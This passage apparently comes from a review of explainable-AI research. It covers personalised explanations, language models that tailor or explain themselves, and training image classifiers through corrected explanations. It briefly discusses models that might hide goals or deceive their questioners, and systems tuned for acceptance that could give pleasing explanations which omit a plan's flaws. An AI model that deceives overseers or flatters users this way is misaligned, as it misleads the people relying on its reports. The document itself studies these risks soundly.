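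The statistical questions differ too. Everyone in the comment study saw the same kind of explanation, so the results show who understood it but not who benefited from it. Older participants might have scored lower on questions about any new software. The results also don't rule out that traits affect which explanation works best. For example, strong and weak readers might do equally well with highlighted words but very differently with a page of prose.

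Some of both groups' findings may be due to chance. Nimmo and colleagues examined eight characteristics and four outcomes, or 32 combinations, so one or two significant results would be unsurprising even if no real relationships existed. The result for openness (p = 0.026) could easily be one of these, though the result for age (p = 0.005) is less likely to be.

The comment study is decent evidence that common traits do little to predict who will understand a simple explanation, but it is weak evidence against trying personalisation where explanations are long and the task is hard. Bahel and colleagues mention a trial in which Hostetter and colleagues found that students learned more when they got one-sentence explanations that depended on whether they cared more about learning or about efficiency. Nimmo and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanations based on personality worked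 better than conventional ones in an e-learning system.

### Fitting explanations to the question

A student's wish to learn or to finish quickly is closer to a goal than to a deep personality trait, and it may be better to adapt explanations to goals. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. For example, a classifier might identify a photo as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. If the user wonders why it did not answer "chickadee", the explanation should point to the colour, but if the alternative is "denim pants", it should point to the wings and beak, because denim is also blue.

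Expertise affects which alternatives people think of, so Weld and Bansal expect the ideal explanation to differ from person to person. But a system could often find out what it needs by asking the user or allowing follow-up questions, without having to know whether the user is conscientious.

Another simple way to tailor explanations is by the user's role. Bahel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detailed explanations than clinicians did. This finding is about preference, though, and people do not always prefer the explanations that help them most.

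### Fitting explanations to the moment

The best-known evidence on timing comes from Lamia Alam's master's thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Explanation on Repairing Trust in AI Diagnostic Systems* (2020). Alam interviewed seven physicians about cases in which they had to revise a diagnosis. The physicians had adapted their explanations to the patient and to the stage of the diagnosis. She then ran two experiments on a simulated diagnosis system and later published them with her supervisor.

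Saying that explanations affect trust and satisfaction only at critical points slightly oversimplifies what Alam and Mueller (2021) found in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*. It also matters that all their participants were undergraduates playing the role of patients.

In the first experiment, 80 students consulted a chatbot called MediBot over six simulated weeks, doing crosswords between appointments. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause of the symptoms. When the patient failed to improve, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to celiac disease. One group received no explanations. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot makes diagnoses and why the first one can be wrong. A third received an explanation every week, with a chart showing the probability of each disease.

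The weekly reasons helped most while the diagnosis was changing, largely preventing a drop in the students' ratings. The tutorial had no such effect, even though it had warned students that this might happen. But by the end, both groups that received explanations were more confident than the control group that they understood why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. Alam and Mueller credit the tutorial in particular with improving understanding, although they found no significant difference when they compared it directly with the weekly reasons.

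The effect of explanations changed significantly over time for five of the six ratings, including satisfaction, but not for trust. The claim about trust therefore depends on the second experiment, in which 113 other students went through a similar case. Alam and Mueller compared no explanation with written reasons, written reasons plus charts, and written reasons plus examples of earlier patients. The charts and the examples both raised trust above the control group in weeks three and four, while MediBot was still getting the diagnosis wrong, but trust did not differ significantly before or after those weeks. Written reasons alone were no better than no explanation on any of the ratings. One result did not fit the pattern, since examples made MediBot seem more accurate from the beginning.

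Consistent with this pattern, the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations had little effect on trust when a system's decisions matched what users expected. Timing also has a practical advantage over personality, because a system can detect a change in its own prediction without knowing anything about the user.

Still, Alam and Mueller did not test whether a system can safely omit explanations the rest of the time. The groups with weekly explanations received them in all six weeks, and the early ones may have prepared students for the later ones. The ratings also do not distinguish deserved from undeserved trust. MediBot always made the best diagnosis the available information allowed, so keeping people satisfied was arguably a good result, but the same charts might also have kept them satisfied with a system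 that reasoned badly.

### Controlled trials from 2025 and 2026

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), one of the more informative recent trials, did not tailor its explanations to users. It randomly assigned participants, who estimated house prices with an AI model, to see no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a counterfactual explanation with specific values, or one with ranges of values.

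The study used stronger measures than self-reports. Participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction, and the second estimate directly tests simulatability. They also chose whether they or the model should make the estimate, and lost points in proportion to the error, so the researchers could observe trust through these choices. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both understanding and trust measured this way, compared with no explanation.

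Everybody in that condition received the same form of explanation, whatever their personality, which makes it a useful baseline for tailoring. A convincing trial would compare personalised explanations with the best single explanation for everyone, rather than with no explanation or a button that people overlook.

Designers who rely on people's own ratings may choose a different form of explanation. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants given counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than participants given feature-based explanations did. The tasks and the counterfactuals differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a system that adapted to such ratings might drop a form of explanation that helps people predict the model. *Towards Balancing Preference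 and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) addresses this risk by personalising explanations to people's performance as well as their preferences.

Performance matters because a persuasive explanation can make people worse at spotting errors. In 2026, DHInsights, a digital health publication, reported on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which physicians and members of the public judged images of skin lesions with AI help. Explanations written by a language model strongly influenced the public's decisions, even when the explanations were wrong.

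## Language models that explain to a particular reader

In the tutoring trials, researchers wrote one set of explanations in advance and changed only how students received them. A language model can write a new version for every reader, so tailoring takes little work. Somebody still has to check that each version suits its reader and, if it explains an AI system, that it is faithful.

### Answers for three levels of education

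In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could write for people with different amounts of schooling. They compiled 13,392 questions about the world rather than about the model itself, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", and prompted GPT-4 to answer each one for someone with an elementary school, high school or graduate education.

For 400 of the questions, people acting as teachers judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the intended level. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided. Their choice matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Most answers seemed right for high school, and a few of those meant for elementary school seemed right for graduate students.

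For comparison, the researchers searched the web for answers to 40 of the questions, and people matched 79% of these answers to the right level. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. The elementary answers came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the graduate answers came from journals and research papers, which are easy to recognise by their style. The researchers told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental words, because it tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" when writing for elementary school. This was a sensible way to focus on content, but it also removed clues to the intended level.

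Automatic measures showed a similar problem. GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 8.5 for graduates, and the words became harder, but the standard readability scores often overlapped between levels.

In a second study, people judged whether the answers met their own needs. On average, they considered GPT-4's answers 20% less suitable than the ones from the web. The gap was widest for people with high school and graduate backgrounds.

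Education is a crude guide to what someone knows, since a physicist may be a beginner in law. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may follow instructions to tailor an explanation to its reader better.

### Explanations of a robot team's plan

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to explaining an AI system. In its two settings, a construction site and a farm, planning software assigns tasks to robots and human workers, and a language model can explain the plan to an AI expert, an expert in another field such as finance, or someone with no relevant expertise.

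Their system, COMPASS, chooses the level of detail, tone and format. It cannot observe how attentive the reader is or how much they understand, so it works with probabilities instead. It also counts how often readers of each type accept or reject an explanation with a given option, such as paragraph format. From these counts it estimates an acceptance rate *r* and gives the option a value:

$$r = \frac{\text{acceptances}+1}{\text{acceptances}+\text{rejections}+2}, \qquad \text{value} = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}$$

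Here κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's likely state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it does not. In a scripted demonstration, AI experts had initially accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. When the counts changed to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, *r* fell from 0.77 to 0.38, the value of a well-suited paragraph fell from 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list.

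The feedback changed only the explanation, not the planner or the language model. COMPASS also optimises for acceptance, so a pleasant explanation that left out a weakness in the plan could score well. The same risk arises when developers train a language model on user ratings.

To test whether the tailoring was noticeable, Vázquez and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 72 explanations and asked five people to identify the intended reader of each. They were right 49.8% of the time for the construction site and 62.4% for the farm, where guessing would again give 33%. The rates reported for the three types of reader average only 45% and 57%, so the overall figures may be slightly too high. In the farm setting, people recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23% of those for non-experts.

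All five raters were academics with a computer science background, so these numbers are rough. A perfect score was unrealistic because the 72 explanations covered every combination of options, including casual summaries for AI experts.

Recognising the intended reader is a fairly weak test of whether an explanation suits that reader, because a computer scientist can tell that a text is meant for beginners even if no beginner would understand it.

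### Letting readers choose the level

A system can let readers decide what they need instead of guessing. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) argue that people's needs depend on the moment as well as on who they are. Even a professor may sometimes want a simple definition of a term from her own field.

They built a chat interface with a slider that changes the complexity of an answer, from 1 (simplest) to 5. Sixteen people, mostly academics in science and engineering, used it to explore an unfamiliar topic and also tried an ordinary chat interface. Thirteen of them valued the slider. In the ordinary chat, seven people typed the level they wanted into their follow-up questions, and four of them had not yet seen the slider. Those four people's requests are better evidence of demand than praise in an interview, because nobody had suggested the idea to them.

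However, ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct. Panigrahi and August therefore tested whether language models can produce five distinct levels. They used 98 scientific questions and requested versions for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The share of unfamiliar words (jargon), the number of separate facts and the length were all supposed to increase at every step. The table shows how often each measure increased at all four steps.

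| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models reliably wrote longer answers for more senior readers, but not reliably more technical ones. GPT-5 mini did worst overall and had also written the answers for the slider, which may explain why participants found neighbouring levels hard to tell apart.

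The test was strict, though. A senior researcher may not need more jargon than a postdoc. Panigrahi and August also describe a rate of 51% as close to chance. That would be true of a single step, but five versions in random order would increase at all four steps only once in 120 attempts on average. When the researchers chose more varied audiences, from a child to an expert, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking got the jargon right for 80% of the questions, but the best rate for all three measures together was only 34%.

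Readers may also choose badly, or the model may not follow their choices. In another part of the robot-plan study, 32 people rated an explanation, selected the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then rated a new version. Across both settings, 85 of the 192 ratings went up, 53 went down and 54 stayed the same. Part of the problem may be that words in the prompts mean something different to readers. Of the 19 people who first received a "high detail" explanation of the construction plan, 12 described it as a summary.

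A system can use a user model to set an explanation's starting level and give the reader a slider to change it. The first guess only has to be reasonable, and the reader's changes would show where it was wrong.

### Simulated readers

Testing every version on people is slow, so researchers often use language models as simulated readers. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) found that only two of the 31 personalisation papers they examined from ACL 2025, a conference on language technology, included studies with real end users.

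They then compared the two approaches on their own system, MyScholarQA, which writes reports on scientific literature. It infers a profile of the user from papers they select, suggests ways to tailor the report, and writes the report after the user edits the suggestions. The reports explain science rather than a model, but they raise the same question of whether a simulated reader can judge what a real one needs.

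In tests with simulated users and automatic judges, MyScholarQA's reports beat all the competing systems on three of five measures. The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used it. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common types of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, some profiles took a feature of one paper and applied it to all of the user's work, and some suggestions were so specific that they would have left useful material out of the report.

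To check whether the automatic tests had looked for the wrong things, Balepur and colleagues told four language models which problems to look for and asked them to predict which outputs users had disliked. Users liked two outputs for every one they disliked, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did better, even when given six examples and the same context that the users had.

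Balepur and colleagues accept that a different prompt or a model trained on more data might succeed. They still consider simulated tests useful as a first check, for example of whether a report's citations support its claims.

### A model that explains itself in conversation

All of these explanations are single texts, which the reader can at most swap for another version. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should explain itself through conversation, as a good teacher would. They call this agentic interpretability and give it three components:

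- Proactive assistance: the model takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the user did not ask about or suggesting what to explore next.
- Multi-turn interaction: the user's understanding develops over a long exchange, with room for questions and corrections.
- Mutual mental models: the model maintains a user model, and the person develops a mental model of the AI.

Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internals and produce something like a saliency map or a description of an internal mechanism. They think the AI needs a user model because it would otherwise have to guess what to explain or else explain everything. The user model can be implicit, as when a chatbot takes account of a user's earlier remark that they know no physics, or it can be an organised record.

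They also value understanding for its own sake, not just for uses like debugging. They worry that people will otherwise fall further and further behind the models they use.

Their examples are hypothetical. In one, developers talk to a model trained on their project's entire history, including experiments, code changes and discussions. The model identifies what a developer has missed and suggests what to try next.

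Another example extends the AlphaZero study, in which human players learned new chess concepts from a game-playing system. A conversational version of that system would find out what a player can almost do alone, then introduce an unfamiliar concept through puzzles at that level. This approach follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

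In the last example, "open-model surgery", researchers switch off or amplify parts of the network while the model describes what has changed. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking.

These examples would explain different things. The chess lessons mostly explain chess. If they improve someone's play, the concept is probably sound, but the model may not have relied on it for any particular move. Only the surgery example directly checks whether the model's account of itself is faithful.

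Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a cooperative model, but in 2025 they thought most advanced models were cooperative enough to make it a good time to start. A conversation can also miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as checking a model for hidden goals. They conjecture that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent while researchers questioned it and altered its internals.

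Even a cooperative model could be wrong about itself, as people often are about why they did something. It could repeat the same mistaken account through a long conversation without contradicting itself, because it would not be hiding anything.

### When the conversation is part of the method

Researchers can run a fixed saliency map method on a thousand images and compare the results with another method's. An explanation given in conversation depends on what the user says, so the user's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and regard it as a major difficulty for evaluation. Even experts with the same training will ask different questions, and a language model can respond very differently to small changes in wording.

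Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that an interpretation is hard to reproduce or compare with anything else if it depends on the path of the conversation. They add that a model can give fluent reasons that do not reflect the computation behind its answer, and that it may make things up, particularly when asked about its own limitations.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model that reads X-rays and, like the classifier, relies on the tag in the corner. One radiologist asks about the lungs and gets a fluent account of white patches. Another asks what else in the image might matter and, after some conversation, learns about the tag. They end up with different beliefs about the same model, and the first has no reason to suspect that the explanation left anything out.

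Kim and colleagues anticipated much of this. One of their answers is that the model could end a conversation by writing a summary, like the minutes of a meeting, for other people to criticise and improve. They also recommend testing whether conversations help people with a real task, such as finding a model's faults faster.

A summary report would help the two radiologists, because comparing their reports would show that only one mentions the tag. But the same model writes the reports, so a false account of the lungs could end up in the summary uncorrected.

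Testing people on a task is a stronger reply if a wrong explanation would make them fail. Finding faults is such a task, because an engineer who believes the explanation about the lungs will not fix the tag. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to a conversation or to ordinary tools and compare the average results, as they do with teaching methods. The conversations can differ, because with enough engineers the variation between them would largely average out.

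This would show whether the method works in general, but the first radiologist still would not know whether her own conversation was accurate. To find out, somebody would have to remove the tag and see what happens to the output.

Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of people for some tests, though they think tests with real tasks remain critical. The MyScholarQA results are a good reason to keep the share of tests with simulated people small.

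### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested a simpler version of self-explanation. They measured simulatability on yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" Participants predicted first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer, and others were justifications that the model wrote afterwards.

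With explanations, the 28 participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Across the 700 altered questions, the improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance.

This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways. With explanations, people did slightly better on five of the seven types of altered question, no better on one and slightly worse on the other.

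The participants' written comments suggest why the benefit was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question, but they often left out the detail that had changed. Sometimes they were misleading, as when one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

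Language models appeared to benefit far more than people. When Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two automatic judges, explanations raised the weaker judge's average accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. These figures are not strictly comparable with the human results, because the judges saw explanations from three models and seem to have been allowed to abstain. But on the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who tested explanations only on simulated readers could badly overestimate how much they help people.

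The experiment does not refute agentic interpretability, because participants could not ask follow-up questions. In a real conversation, someone unsure about the police officers could have asked about them. Hong and Roth also used an old model and general knowledge questions. Still, the large rise in confidence should worry anyone who wants models to explain themselves, because a longer and friendlier conversation might raise confidence further.

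### The system's picture of its user

A system that adapts to its user can also be wrong about the user. These errors are easiest to spot if people can read the user model. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed a readable user model for a kitchen assistant and a hospital patrol robot. For each user, the system keeps a list of sentences the person has probably learned, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". A language model adds to the list after every explanation.

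When the user asks a new question, the system looks for related sentences and estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one:

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *t* is the time since the system last updated the sentence, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ is 0.1 per week, the probability is 90% after one week and 37% after ten. The explanation is shorter when the user is likely to remember more.

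Gebellí and colleagues compared three designs. In the one that worked best, the language model first writes a full explanation without any information about the user. A separate step then shortens it, but only if the list contains something relevant. This order would also make it easier to protect faithfulness, because a reviewer can check the short version against the full one for essential omissions. But the researchers tested the designs only on simulated interactions, and the list assumes that people learn what the robot tells them.

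MyScholarQA's profiles of real users misdescribed the users' fields and exaggerated how widely some statements applied. One profile from the tests with simulated users inferred from "slightly awkward phrasing" in an author's papers that the author might not be a native English speaker. MyScholarQA displays such inferences, so users can edit them or switch them off.

An ordinary chatbot may form a similar picture of its user without displaying it. Kim and colleagues warn that this picture can affect a model's behaviour in subtle and undesired ways. Suppose the X-ray model infers from a few casually written messages that the radiologist is a patient. It may switch to simpler words, which would only be a nuisance, but it may also leave out the tag as a technicality. She would see a clear and friendly answer, with no sign that another reader would have received a different one.

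For this claim, Kim and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who built a dashboard that showed users the model's representation of them and let them change it. With such a dashboard, the radiologist could see that the model had represented her as a patient and correct the mistake. Her correction would change the answers she gets without retraining the model.

The dashboard's display is an explanation of the model, so it also has to be faithful. If it shows "radiologist" while the model still responds to the user's casual style, she will have less control than she thinks. She can test this by changing the entry and asking the same question again, which should change the wording of the answer but not the diagnosis.

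## Correcting an image classifier by correcting its explanations

A radiologist's correction has to enter the model's training to change the model itself and not just an explanation, but ordinary training uses only inputs and correct answers. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) illustrates the problem with a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing them out. The boy then calls an old red Beetle a sports car because he thinks all sports cars are red. Seeing many more cars would eventually correct him, but telling him that the colour doesn't matter would be quicker.

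### From word weights to neural networks

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) trace the idea of telling a learning program which features matter back at least to a 1990 paper by Croft and Das. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues trained text classifiers with "annotator rationales", passages that people marked to justify their own labels rather than to correct the model's judgements.

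Teso and colleagues credit the developers of EluciDebug, the email-sorting system, with the first framework that explicitly used a model's explanations to collect feedback. EluciDebug's users could correct the model directly because it had a separate weight for every word. A neural network has no single parameter for the corner of an X-ray, so an image-classification system has to convert a user's mark on that corner into a training penalty or new training examples.

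### The right-reason loss

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a penalty based on the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A large gradient over the hospital's tag means the classifier is sensitive to the tag.

The user's feedback mask has the value 1 for every pixel she marks as irrelevant and 0 for every other pixel. Multiplying the gradients by the mask removes the unmarked pixels from the calculation. Squaring the results makes positive and negative gradients count equally and makes large ones especially costly. The full training objective is

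$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{prediction error}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2}_{\text{right-reason loss}} + \lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight regularisation}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class *k* for image *n*, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The value of pixel *d* is $x_{nd}$, its entry in the mask is $A_{nd}$, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters small. If nobody has marked anything, the middle term is zero and training proceeds as normal.

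The researchers also considered rewarding large gradients in relevant areas, but nobody knows how large the gradient over a lung should be, and it should be small when the model is very sure of its answer. The gradient over an irrelevant tag, however, should be close to zero.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose such settings by measuring accuracy on validation images held back from training. But validation images often contain the same shortcut, so choosing λ this way would favour a value that lets the model keep using it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the prediction error and the right-reason loss are roughly equal. In their tests, setting λ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the model did no better than guessing.

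### A worked example

Suppose a very simple classifier calculates a pneumonia score from two features, a white patch in the lung ($x_1$) and the hospital's tag ($x_2$). Each feature is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and the score is

$$s = 0.5\,x_1 + 2\,x_2.$$

The gradient of this score is just the two weights, (0.5, 2), so the classifier is four times as sensitive to the tag as to the lung. The radiologist marks the tag as irrelevant, which gives the mask (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, take the gradient of the score itself instead of the log probabilities. With λ = 1, the right-reason loss is

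$$(0 \times 0.5)^2 + (1 \times 2)^2 = 4.$$

In general it is the square of the second weight, $w_2^2$, which has a slope of $2w_2 = 4$. Training moves each weight against the slope by an amount that depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the penalty alone gives

$$w_2 = 2 - 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6,$$

while the first weight stays at 0.5. Every further step removes another fifth of the second weight, leaving about 0.21 after ten steps.

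In real training, the prediction error pushes the tag's weight up for as long as the tag helps the classifier predict the labels. If it did so with a constant slope of 1, it would balance the penalty at $w_2 = 0.5$, and the classifier would still rely on the tag a little. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty deliberately, because people's masks can be imprecise. The penalty also teaches the classifier nothing about lungs. The first weight can grow only because relying less on the tag increases the prediction error.

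### Tests with a planted shortcut

To test the loss, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without masks classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Training with masks over the squares raised test accuracy to 96%, the level the same kind of network reached when trained on ordinary digits. The masks came from the researchers, who knew where they had put the squares, rather than from users.

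In another experiment, the images followed two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. Masks over the corners made it learn the top-row rule, but this took around 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks were enough.

Speed was another reason to use input gradients, because training recalculates the explanations at every step. On a laptop, an input gradient for a digit took 0.000045 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME, which tests many altered versions of an input. Researchers have since adapted the loss to signals recorded over time and to graphs.

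Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It trains one model, automatically masks the features that model was most sensitive to, and trains another that must rely on different features. An expert can then compare the models and choose one. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was already as accurate as one trained on ordinary digits. This is easier for the expert, who only has to recognise good reasons for a prediction, but she still has to trust the explanations she is comparing.

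### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, took the other route. Their method, CAIPI, uses LIME for its explanations (the name refers to caipirinhas, which contain limes). The system repeatedly chooses an example and shows the user its prediction and explanation. What happens next depends on her verdict:

- If both are right, she does nothing.
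- If the prediction is wrong, she gives the correct label and can ignore the explanation.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant.

In the last case, CAIPI copies the example several times, keeping the label but changing the value of the marked part. If she marks two parts and the system makes three copies for each, it adds six examples to the training data. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or taken from another training example of the same class. The third option would usually leave the hospital's tag in the image, because most of the other pneumonia images have the tag too.

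Suppose an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia has both the white patch and the tag, so the simple classifier gives it a score of 2.5. A copy without the tag scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which wrongly indicates that the patient is healthy. One training step on this copy, with the logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights from (0.5, 2) to about (0.58, 1.92). This step strengthens the true feature as well as weakening the shortcut, whereas the penalty only weakened the shortcut.

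This approach works with any model, including those whose gradients can't be calculated. It also relies less on the explanation, which only has to help the user notice the problem, because the copies then train the model's output directly. However, someone has to decide what a realistic alteration looks like. Replacing a tag in a corner is easy, but replacing a subtle difference in contrast across the whole image is not.

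Teso and Kersting also warn that explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, when the model has learned very little. They suggest waiting a few rounds before showing any.

### Clothes, horses and sugar beet

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared the two approaches on images of clothes with the same kind of grey squares. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image, which the researchers call a counterexample, raised this to 82% but doubled the size of the training set. With three or five copies per image, accuracy reached 85%, the same as with the right-reason loss. The researchers simulated the user, who always marked the whole square and nothing else.

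They also trained a network to recognise animals and buses in photos, where the horse photos had a source tag in the corner. After retraining with the right-reason loss, the maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The network may have lost a clue that also worked on the test photos, or retraining may have damaged something useful. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

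Their main study involved a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. The researchers photographed small discs of sugar beet leaf, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The 2,410 images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera does. A network detected infection with 99% balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight so that guessing scores 50%. The score seemed suspiciously high for a difficult task. Saliency maps showed that for infected leaves the network focused on the agar, the jelly under the disc, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently under healthy and infected leaves.

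A plant biologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned her decision into a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, and retrained the network with a version of the right-reason loss. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots. The judgement came from a real expert, but the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction instead of having her inspect and correct thousands of images one at a time.

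To check whether the network had changed, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average value. When they used the average of the background areas, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. When they used the average of whole images, the original fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the retrained one scored 82%. This is much better evidence than the maps because it doesn't depend on any explanation method. The retrained network still lost 8 to 13 percentage points, though, so it may still have relied partly on the background, or the artificial images may have confused it.

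The method worked less well on ordinary colour images of the same leaves. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000 and could not get the network to ignore the background completely. They suggest that these images contain less information about the disease, which would leave the network with no good alternative to the agar.

The paper also includes a survey of 106 people who watched a simulated AI learn a simple rule about black-and-white patterns. People trusted it less when its explanations settled on a wrong rule, even though its predictions had become perfect. Correct explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with no explanations. Participants could not correct the explanations, so the survey did not test whether being able to correct them builds trust.

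### Six methods compared

By 2022, Friedrich and colleagues could compare six methods of this kind, using their four-step description of XIL. The table shows the results for images of clothes with grey squares. The network scored 58.3% without corrections, compared with 89.1% for one trained on images without squares. The "meaningless" masks covered a small strip at the edge of the image that contained neither clothes nor a square, so a good method should have almost no effect when given them.

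| Method | How it uses the mask | Accuracy with correct masks | Accuracy with meaningless masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | penalty on input gradients | 89.4% | 59.7% |
| RRR-G | penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 78.6% | 66.2% |
| RBR | penalty based on influence functions | 87.6% | 21.0% |
| CDEP | penalty on the marked region's contribution | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| HINT | reward for using the clothes | 58.2% | 55.1% |
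| CE | altered copies, as in CAIPI | 87.7% | 57.1% |

RRR is the original right-reason loss. RRR-G applies it to Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, and RBR applies it to influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the model.

The original loss did best, and the meaningless masks had no effect on it. CDEP improved accuracy almost as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones, so most of its benefit probably had nothing to do with the feedback. Without the test on meaningless masks, CDEP would have looked like a moderately successful way to learn from users. HINT, the only method that rewarded right reasons, did not help on these images, since rewarding a network for using the clothes does not stop it from also using the square.

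The researchers also tried masks that covered only half of each square. The results varied by method, although the researchers conclude that half masks worked nearly as well as complete ones for all of them. On the digit images, altered copies improved accuracy by 20 percentage points with complete masks but only 6.7 with half masks, because the uncovered half of the square still revealed the answer. The gain from RRR-G fell from 18.5 to 9.5 points, while the gain from the original loss barely changed.

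The original loss needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, whereas altered copies needed considerably more. Most of the methods, but not CDEP or RBR, could also repair a network that had already learned the shortcut, which matters because retraining a large model from scratch is expensive.

The one real-world task in the comparison was to classify photos of skin lesions, some of which had a coloured patch beside the lesion. None of the methods improved accuracy, which was 88.4% without corrections. However, after the researchers penalised the network for relying on the coloured patches, they noticed from the maps that it was responding to dark corners in the photos, another shortcut they had not known about. A user might therefore have to repeat the loop several times, removing one shortcut after another.

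All the feedback in this comparison came from masks that the researchers already had or generated automatically. The comparison shows what the methods can do with a given mask, but not whether people would notice the shortcut or mark it correctly.

### What theory guarantees

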